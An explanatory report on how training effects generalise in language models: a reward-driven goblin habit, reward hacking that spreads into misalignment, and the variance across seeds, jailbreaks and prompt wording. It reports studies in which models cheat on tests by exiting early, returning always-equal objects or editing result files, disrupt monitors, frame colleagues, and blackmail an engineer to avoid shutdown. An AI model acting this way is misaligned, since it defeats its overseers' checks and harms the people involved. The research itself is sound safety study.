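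That concentration might have come from the standing instruction for Nerdy, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, rather than from a reward. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

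This did not explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary answers. The reward had applied only with the Nerdy instruction, but OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. If mentions tripled with it, for example, they also roughly tripled without it.

OpenAI infers from these measurements that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to everything else. The parallel rise could also have happened if some other part of training encouraged creatures everywhere, but the biased reward makes transfer much more likely. A second training run without that reward, with everything else the same, would test this properly, but OpenAI did not report one. The 76.2% figure shows the direction of the bias but not its size. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward could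 have favoured the playfulness rather than the goblins.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful outputs contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in its training attempts. Developers reuse some of those attempts as fine-tuning examples, which makes a model trained on them even more likely to mention goblins. The habit can therefore continue after the original reward ends and pass to a later model.

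GPT-5.5 seems to have inherited the habit in this way. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instruction, but it doesn't show how much the recycled examples contributed, since GPT-5.5 may also have received the faulty reward.

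OpenAI resorted to a written instruction for Codex, its coding agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model from mentioning these creatures, or any other animal, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

OpenAI had designed the reward itself, and it still learned of the habit from complaints and a colleague's hunch.

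### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

The same mechanism is more worrying when the rewarded habit is cheating. In 2024 Anthropic reported that models trained on a series of tasks with mildly flawed rewards sometimes went on to overwrite their own reward. Training the models to be harmless barely changed how often they did this.

Cheating can spread from one programming task to another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small Qwen models that had learned to cheat in training also cheated on HumanEval and on harder problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The cheating rate was lower on LeetCode, perhaps only because it is harder to cheat successfully there. When cheating began, the true reward, which measures whether the model has really solved the task, levelled off in two models and fell in two others. Developers could use this change as a warning sign, though those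 able to measure the true reward on every task would probably have trained on it instead.

Cheating may also lead to wider misbehaviour, but this is less certain. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in Anthropic's own coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests, much as models do after fine-tuning on insecure code. Outsiders could not tell whether this was peculiar to Claude, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights or the details of its training. In March 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with four open models. They used Olmo with 7 and 32 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

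The researchers rewarded the models mainly for passing tests on hard programming problems, and left three ways to cheat. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or alter the file that reports the results. A model can't be rewarded for a trick it never tries, so the researchers told the models about the tricks in one of two ways. In one version, the instructions described the tricks and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most settings. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described the tricks, and the instructions didn't mention them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

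Golechha and colleagues then tested the cheating models on unrelated misbehaviour. These are the misalignment rates for the models that had learned of the tricks from documents:

| Model | Training run | General questions from the insecure-code work | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | First | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
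| Olmo 7B | Second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B | First | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the misbehaviour is in the last column. A tester who had asked only the general questions would have seen little wrong with a model that framed a colleague 65% of the time. Some of the misbehaviour may not come from cheating. As a control, the researchers gave models the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control, but the difference was less clear for the smaller one because its control had also become more misaligned.

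The kind of misbehaviour also depended on the model. When the tricks were in the instructions, GPT-OSS 20B disrupted a monitor in 18% of cases and framed a colleague in 4%, while the smaller Olmo model disrupted a monitor in 1% and framed a colleague in 18%. In a third version, caused by a configuration mistake, the models received both the documents and the instructions. All four learned to cheat. Three became significantly more misaligned overall, but GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned.

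Developers often penalise a model during training for moving away from its starting version. With a larger penalty, Olmo models more often wrote out an apparently honest attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. They also showed less misalignment on the other tests, though Golechha and colleagues warn that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model whose written reasoning is unfaithful. This finding comes from only a few runs.

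The replication provides much stronger evidence that faulty rewards teach cheating than that cheating spreads into general misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the inconsistency. Three tricks are easy to memorise, so a model may learn them separately without acquiring a general tendency to seek reward. Open models may also associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of identity, so that doing a bad thing has less effect on the character they present.

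### Training that does not spread far enough

Developers have the opposite problem when they want good behaviour to spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such dilemmas.

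The obvious remedy is to train on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of them, and misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and had far more success:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
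| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because 3 million tokens of advice conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that resembled the test much more closely. In the advice conversations, the assistant faces no dilemma and takes no action. The model trained on them also had the best overall result in a broader audit of misbehaviour. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

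A good score on the dilemmas could also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure arose because nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of chat. In their view, that training had little effect when the model had to act on its own with tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, much of it from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

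Most of these experiments used fine-tuning, which is quicker to repeat, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat tasks and varied the standing instructions more. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though it never needed the tools. The benefits of training on documents about the constitution also persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

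Training still seems to change behaviour only narrowly in many cases. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Can anyone tell in advance which will happen?

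A preference for goblins spread well beyond the setting that rewarded it, while thousands of examples of good conduct barely changed behaviour in very similar dilemmas. The two research teams offer related explanations. If a model can satisfy its training with a narrow rule, such as three memorised tricks or a refusal in one type of story, it may learn only that rule. Training on varied tasks, or on answers that give reasons, is harder to satisfy with a narrow rule and so should have wider effects.

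This is a sensible guide for designing training but a poor basis for predicting its effects. Betley and colleagues used a very narrow dataset of insecure code, yet training on it led to talk of killing people. GPT-OSS 120B moved in the opposite direction from three other models under the same treatment. Kutasov and colleagues say that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what their methods will do in new settings.

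Looking inside the model may eventually help predict these changes, and Lindsey says one reason for the team's present work is to anticipate how training affects alignment. Anthropic has already found "persona vectors", directions in a model's hidden states that become active before it gives an evil, sycophantic or invented answer. Detecting what kind of answer an existing model is about to give is much easier than forecasting how a reward will affect a model that has yet to be trained.

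For now, developers mostly discover unintended changes by observing a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* disclosed six unexpected or concerning behaviours in September 2026, all of which were found during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). But Anthropic writes in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, which will help if future problems are similar. Developers can also compare a model's answers with and without a rewarded instruction throughout training, as OpenAI did for the word "goblin", but they first have to suspect which word to check.

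## Do two models trained in the same way behave in the same way?

If a developer trains two models with the same data, architecture, hyperparameters and rewards, the models will usually have almost the same loss and similar average scores. But they will often answer the same question differently, and each may refuse some harmful requests that the other accepts.

Two training runs with the same setup usually use different random seeds, so they start with different weights and process the data in a different order. In fine-tuning, every copy starts from the same pretrained weights, so a new seed changes only the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights the developer adds, such as an adapter.

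Small differences between two runs' weights grow because each correction depends on the current weights as well as the current batch. The same text therefore produces slightly different corrections in each run, which move the weights further apart. Training pushes both runs towards a low loss, but not towards the same weights.

### Many solutions to one problem

Suppose a toy model has only two weights, u and v, and the training data establish only that u + v = 10. Training might end at u = 5 and v = 5, or at u = 9 and v = 1, depending on the starting weights. Both solutions fit every training example and would pass a test on new examples of the same kind. But if a user then asks for u − v, a model with the first solution would answer 0, and a model with the second would answer 8.

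D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. A developer cannot use the usual test score to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on chance.

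Some failures come from a misleading pattern in the training data rather than from underspecification. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and an image model trained on such photographs can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. The ink does predict the diagnosis in those photographs, so the best-scoring model will use it. A retrained copy would probably have the same fault, whereas copies retrained with an underspecified procedure have different faults.

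To tell the two apart, D'Amour and colleagues train several copies of a model with different random seeds and give them a stress test, which measures a specific behaviour that the usual score doesn't cover. The test might compare accuracy across groups of patients, use images from a different camera, or change one detail of an input. If every copy does equally badly, the problem is probably in the data, but if the copies' results differ, the training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in every field they examined, including medical imaging, language and health records.

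An earlier experiment shows how much models trained in the same way can differ. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google model that classifies text, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples like those in the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

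The copies then took a test with 30 categories of sentences, designed to expose shallow rules. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "the lawyer visited the doctor" but doesn't imply it. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%. In another category it ranged from 4% to 76%, but the copies were much more consistent in most others. The two wide ranges probably arose because word overlap was a good enough guide in the training data that a copy relying on it could score as well as one that had learned more grammar. BERT is long obsolete, but this explanation doesn't depend on its age.

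### Stable averages, different answers

Copies can disagree on ordinary test questions too. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On COPA, a reasoning test with two options per question, the copies averaged 73.2% correct, but two copies chose the same option on only 67.6% of questions. They would have agreed on about 61% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so knowing which questions one copy got wrong would have helped little in predicting another's mistakes. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, by contrast, the copies averaged 95.7% correct and agreed on 98.1% of items, so they mostly made the same mistakes.

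These experiments varied only the fine-tuning. To study variation in pretraining, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025, *PolyPythias*) assembled 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs used the same 300 billion tokens of English text and the same hyperparameters, but different seeds, which changed the starting weights and the contents of each batch. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds, so a developer could have forecast it from any normal run of the same size.

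The individual answers were much less consistent. On two science tests, Cohen's kappa between models with different seeds was only about 0.5 at the end of training. If every question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same option 62.5% of the time. The models did better than chance on both tests, so pure guessing can't explain the disagreement. But on many questions, models this small probably give their top options nearly equal probabilities, so a slight difference in the weights can easily change which one they pick.

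Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000, and stayed there. Over the remaining steps, each model's answers moved closer to its own final answers but no closer to those of the other models trained in the same way.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, meaning that their final accuracy on at least one task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for models of their size. Both were among the ten largest models, and in both the loss had spiked during training. Predicting that a run will match the average can therefore occasionally be badly wrong, though a developer who watches the loss would have some warning. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they suspect these reflect unreliable tests more than real differences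 between the models.

The loss varies even less than average accuracy. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082, or roughly 0.2% of the loss, when both the starting weights and the data order changed. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Five runs for each figure are too few to make the differences between them reliable, but changing either one alone seems to produce most of the variation seen when both change.

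The same experiment also shows that the models had learned different things. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models, the loss fell, which would not have happened if the models had been identical. Three models combined reached a lower loss than the researchers thought a single model of any size could reach on the same data.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at which predictions differ. They took five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and compared the probabilities the models gave to every possible next token, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

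```
KL(p, q) = sum over tokens of  p(token) × log( p(token) / q(token) )
```

Here p and q are two models' probabilities. The divergence is zero if p and q are identical. If one model gives each of two tokens a 50% chance and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

The models went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps, they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. Up to about step 256, they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text and did so in different ways. After that, they slowly became more alike again. The loss fell almost throughout, so the models were getting better at predicting text even while they were becoming less alike.

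By the end of training, the models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They differed much more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions for rare tokens were further apart than before training, when they had been similar only because none of the models had learned anything. Since common words dominate the average loss, this helps explain how models with the same loss can give different answers to a question that depends on a rare name or noun.

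Larger models became alike again faster in the last phase, and the smallest never really did. This is the best evidence that the seed might matter less in larger models, but the largest model that Fehlauer and colleagues studied had only 410 million weights.

### When a score is too noisy to use

Whether a score is stable enough depends on what a developer wants to compare. A two-point difference between seeds hardly matters when comparing a model with 14 million weights to one with 410 million, but it can hide the difference between two good data recipes or, as with Canon layers, between two architectures. When Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights using eight seeds, accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. HellaSwag was one of the few fairly stable benchmarks.

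*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of variation in a test score. Seed noise is variation between runs with different starting weights, data-order noise is variation between runs that see the same data in a different order, and checkpoint noise is variation between saved copies from one run. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the accuracy of one model with about a billion weights varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints, although its training was nearly finished.

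Measuring seed noise directly requires many training runs. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models of about a billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and compared the noise across benchmarks. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more seed noise and data-order noise. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in seed noise and 86% in data-order noise. A developer can therefore use the last few checkpoints of one run to estimate which scores would change most in a new run.

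They then compare this noise with the signal, which is how far apart different models score:

```
signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score
noise  = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / mean score
```

Three benchmarks show why both are necessary. These are the values for models with about 1.5 billion weights:

| Benchmark | Signal | Noise | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
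| HellaSwag | 0.180 | 0.005 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.193 | 0.021 | 9.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.9 |

The models' scores are about equally spread on all three, but on MBPP the noise is larger than the spread, so ranking small models by that score is nearly useless. At 7 billion weights, the ratio of spread to noise on MBPP rises to 5.1. Across benchmarks, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how reliably small models' scores predicted which of two data recipes was better, the problem Magnusson and colleagues studied. Neither the spread nor the noise was much use alone for predicting that reliability.

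The shortcut gives the likely size of a change in the average score, but not its direction or which answers will change. A standard deviation can also mislead when the results fall into separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, models trained on addition either learned to handle longer sums than those in their training data or largely failed to, depending on the seed. At many model sizes, few models scored near the average.

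Something similar may happen when developers fine-tune current models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open mixture-of-experts models with 21 to 36 billion weights to write out their reasoning in Greek. Accuracy barely changed. They thought the data was the problem and built five more training sets over several weeks before they repeated one run with different seeds. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured.

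The low run fell behind mostly on logic questions, where it scored 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two. It also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. All three models reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to, so a developer could have predicted that behaviour but not their accuracy.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos worked out how many runs of each option a developer would need to detect a real difference of Δ points:

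```
n ≈ 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²
```

The standard deviation between seeds, σ, was 4.4 points. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the largest effect measured, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 runs of each option, and an effect of 3.2 points would have needed about 40. The estimate of σ is very rough because it comes from only three runs, but it still seems safe to conclude that one run of each option is not enough. The same caution applies to unwanted habits, since three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure code became significantly misaligned with only one of two seeds.

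### Which harmful requests will a model refuse?

The most thorough experiment on retraining and safety concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Testers usually look for jailbreaks on one finished model and attribute the ones they find to its data and safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same jailbreaks work on another model trained in the same way.

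Chang and colleagues started with Magnusson and colleagues' 75 base models. Each model has a billion weights, and the set covers 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. Chang and colleagues post-trained every base model twice on the same examples, which included refusals of harmful requests, in a different order each time. This produced 150 models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model decided whether each answer was a refusal. A model's profile lists how often it failed to refuse each prompt. The researchers compared two models by calculating the correlation between their profiles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rise and fall exactly in step from prompt to prompt.

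Since 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

```
corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)
```

A model's reliability is how well its profile would agree with a new profile of the same model. It was estimated by comparing the model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. For example, if the measured correlation between two models is 0.90 and each has a reliability of 0.96, the corrected correlation is 0.94.

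The table gives the average corrected correlation and two more practical measures. The first is how often a prompt that one model answered at least nine times in ten was equally effective on the other. The second, in the last column, concerns jailbreak templates, which are reusable wordings that testers can combine with different requests. It is how often a template that scored 10 to 20 points higher than another on one model scored lower than it on the other.

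| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Equally effective prompts | Reversed leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, post-trained twice | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the run nor the recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation between two models' profiles by 0.173, while changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest when models shared a pretraining run, lower when they shared only the recipe, and lowest when they shared neither. Based on the squared correlations, one model's profile accounts for about 97% of the variation in another's in the first case, 66% in the second, and 61% in the third. Someone who wants to know which jailbreaks will work on a model therefore learns far more from another version of the same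 base model than from a new model trained on the same data.

Retrained models still fail on many of the same prompts. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a new run of the same recipe. The prompts worked about 93% as often on the new model as on the original. Much of this agreement arises because nearly every model refuses the plainest harmful requests and fails on the most effective templates. In the part of the test where the researchers could remove the general effect of each template and each request, doing so increased the gap between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe from 0.210 to 0.525.

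For the average failure rate, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for the remaining 19%. The margins of error are wide, from 12% to 70% for the recipe alone, but the data clearly matter more for how often a model fails than for which prompts cause the failures. The seed can account for 19% here while hardly affecting the correlation because a correlation ignores the overall level. If one model failed 5 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, the correlation between them would still be 1.

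One model per recipe is a weak basis for a decision, even one that depends only on the recipe's average behaviour. In 23.4% of cases, Chang and colleagues ranked two recipes in the opposite order when they compared one model from each instead of all six. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.4 points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other. With three base models per recipe, the typical error fell to 2.0 points.

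The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. The researchers took one post-trained version of each of the 75 base models and looked for the most similar profile among the other versions. They found the correct base model every time, and 98% of the time with just 50 random prompts. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar base model was much harder. They got 24 out of 50 right, compared with about two expected from guessing. These tests covered only models with the same post-training recipe, so the method may not work on a model fine-tuned for another purpose.

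All these results depend on the judge model, which could have exaggerated the effect. Two versions of the same base model often give nearly identical answers, so the judge might make the same mistake on both and make them look more alike than they are. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. Their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, and they settled the disagreements by discussion. Models that shared a run were more strongly correlated than models that shared only a recipe, by 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The judge may therefore have inflated the gap somewhat, but it didn't create it. With only 100 prompts, the interval around the human figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

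The judge was much less reliable for absolute rates. It counted 52.8% of answers as failures to refuse, but an audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. The breakdown of the variation in average rates takes this error into account.

### The same seed can give a different model

Reusing the same seed made very little difference to how similar the resulting models were. Chang and colleagues trained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, data and code, and the starting weights were identical to the last bit. After the usual post-training, models from runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds on this data recipe and 0.985 for two versions of a single run.

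The probable cause is rounding. A graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in parallel, rounding as it goes. The order of addition can change from run to run, which can change the last digits of the result. In short test runs, nearly all the blocks of weights differed after one step, by about 2.5 parts in a million. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. By the end of full training, a rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were. But the rerun's loss on new text stayed within about 0.01 of the average for the original runs.

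Two more runs combined the starting weights of one base model with the data order of another. Sharing only the weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither. The reruns used different hardware from the original, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because two reruns on the same type of machine were not clearly more alike. On harmless prompts, models with the same seed were slightly less alike than models with different seeds, so the small benefit of sharing a seed seen on jailbreaks may not be general. All of these results come from repeating a single base model.

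Replaying a training run exactly requires the hardware to do its arithmetic in a fixed order, which Kim and colleagues arranged for most of their runs. Exact replay helps find bugs and check a developer's claims about a model, but it doesn't help predict how the next model will behave.

### What about larger models?

The repeated pretraining runs described so far produced models with at most about 1.3 billion weights, because repeating larger runs takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues needed about four days on eight graphics processors, or about 745 processor-hours, to rerun one of the billion-weight models. An earlier team led by Madaan pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, each of which took about 15,000 hours on older processors. Frontier models are far larger and remain untested in this way.

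The evidence on whether larger models behave more alike is mixed. The work on convergence suggests that models trained on the same data become more alike as they get larger. In the refusal experiment, the gap between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, which is at best a slight decline. The Greek experiment shows that the seed can still matter a great deal when developers fine-tune models with tens of billions of weights, but all of its repeated runs began from the same pretrained model. Commercial models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, while the models in the refusal experiment had none. Reinforcement learning might make models from different runs more alike by training them towards the same behaviour, or it might add more random variation.

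Differences between training runs don't affect a customer who uses one finished model until the developer replaces it with a model from a new pretraining run. Even if the data and average scores are the same, the customer should repeat any tests of individual questions and refusals, because the old results may not apply to the new model.

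## How much does the wording of an instruction change the result?

People rarely use the same words to ask a model for the same thing, but testers usually word each question in only one way. How well their results apply to other wordings depends partly on whether the new wording changes the meaning.

Changing a prompt's layout, using a synonym, making a typo or reordering the answer options doesn't change the task. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives clinical examples, such as writing "five mg" for "5 mg". The correct answer stays the same, so a model that answers the two versions differently must be wrong at least once. Adding an instruction to be cautious or another fact about the patient changes the request, so a good model may have reason to answer differently.

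Some experiments change both the wording and the content of an instruction. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions, but some versions added unrelated background or vague terms such as "roughly". The differences in answer quality therefore can't all be due to wording.

When researchers separated the effects of meaning and wording, meaning mattered more. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which pressured models to abandon correct answers, changing the kind of pressure had about twice the effect of rewording it. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that an instruction to consider several approaches made three models reason for longer in all four wordings. The increase ranged from 3.0 times for the concise wording to 6.7 times for the wordy one, so the direction was much easier to predict than the size.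 Even the direction can be unexpected. Kouremetis's harsher warning against cheating increased cheating in four models.

### How a small change flips an answer

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a test in which Phi-3-mini, a small open model, was given a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The model correctly answered A when heat was listed first. It still answered A when heat was moved to B, C or D, so it was wrong in three of the four orders.

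When heat was at B or C, the model gave it a probability of 44% and gave 56% to whichever option was at A. The other two options got almost nothing, so the content did affect the result, but the first position had a slightly stronger effect than heat did.

Log-odds show why such a preference matters on some questions and not on others. If p is the probability of the right answer, then

```
log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )
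```

Suppose a new wording lowers the log-odds of the right answer to a two-option question by 0.25. If its probability was 52%, it falls to 46%, and a model that always picks the likelier option now gets the question wrong. If its probability was 95%, it falls only to 94%, and the model still answers correctly. The same change in log-odds therefore affects the score only when the two options were nearly tied.

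Rewording an instruction can change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same, because the model computes with tokens rather than meanings. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) notes that a tiny edit can change where the tokenizer splits the text, which affects every later step. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), prompts with the same meaning did not cluster tightly in the models' hidden states. The standard text around a question also contributed more than the question itself to the raw scores behind the probabilities.

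### Formatting in the models of 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much formatting alone could change a model's accuracy. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, keeping the instruction and the worked examples the same. The formats differed in details such as spaces, colons, capital letters and option numbering. They defined the spread as the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

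Accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points across prompt formats in LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, the model had to identify whether a stereotype in a passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four labels would score about 25%, so the format with colons probably biased the model towards particular wrong labels.

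The median spread was smaller than these extremes, at 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5 it was 6.4 points, even with 320 formats to choose from. The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it grows as more formats are tried. Trying twenty formats instead of ten would increase it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The spread is therefore a guide to the worst case, and two formats picked at random would usually differ by less.

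Sclar and colleagues could not find a simple rule for which formats would work. They built chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy moved steadily in one direction. It did in about a third of the chains, which is the share expected if the three scores were in random order. A format that suited one model also did not reliably suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, switching to a different format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. Mizrahi and colleagues found similar reversals when they paraphrased instructions for 20 models on 39 tasks, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

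### Right answers marked wrong

Faulty scoring can also make a score change with the wording. Suppose a question asks how a captain died, and the answer key has "he drowned". With one template (the standard text around the question), the model replies "He drowned." With another, it replies "By drowning." Both replies are right, but a program that counts matching words gives the second no credit. If switching templates causes this on 30 questions out of 100, the score falls by 30 points even though the answers are still correct.

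Multiple-choice tests can fail in a similar way. A common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the option letters as the next token. Suppose the model is about to write "The answer is C", so "The" has a probability of 97%. The option letters have at most the remaining 3% between them, and if A has 1.0% and C has 0.8%, the program records A.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from such scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates each. They scored the answers with rigid methods like these, where these existed, and again with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points with that scoring and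 half a point with the judge.

The table shows how similar the models' rankings were under two templates, on average, where 1 means the same order. The first three rows, which are the multiple-choice benchmarks, cover only the four open models. For the last column, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Agreement on ranking, rigid scoring | Agreement on ranking, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
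|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | – | 0.81 | 88% |

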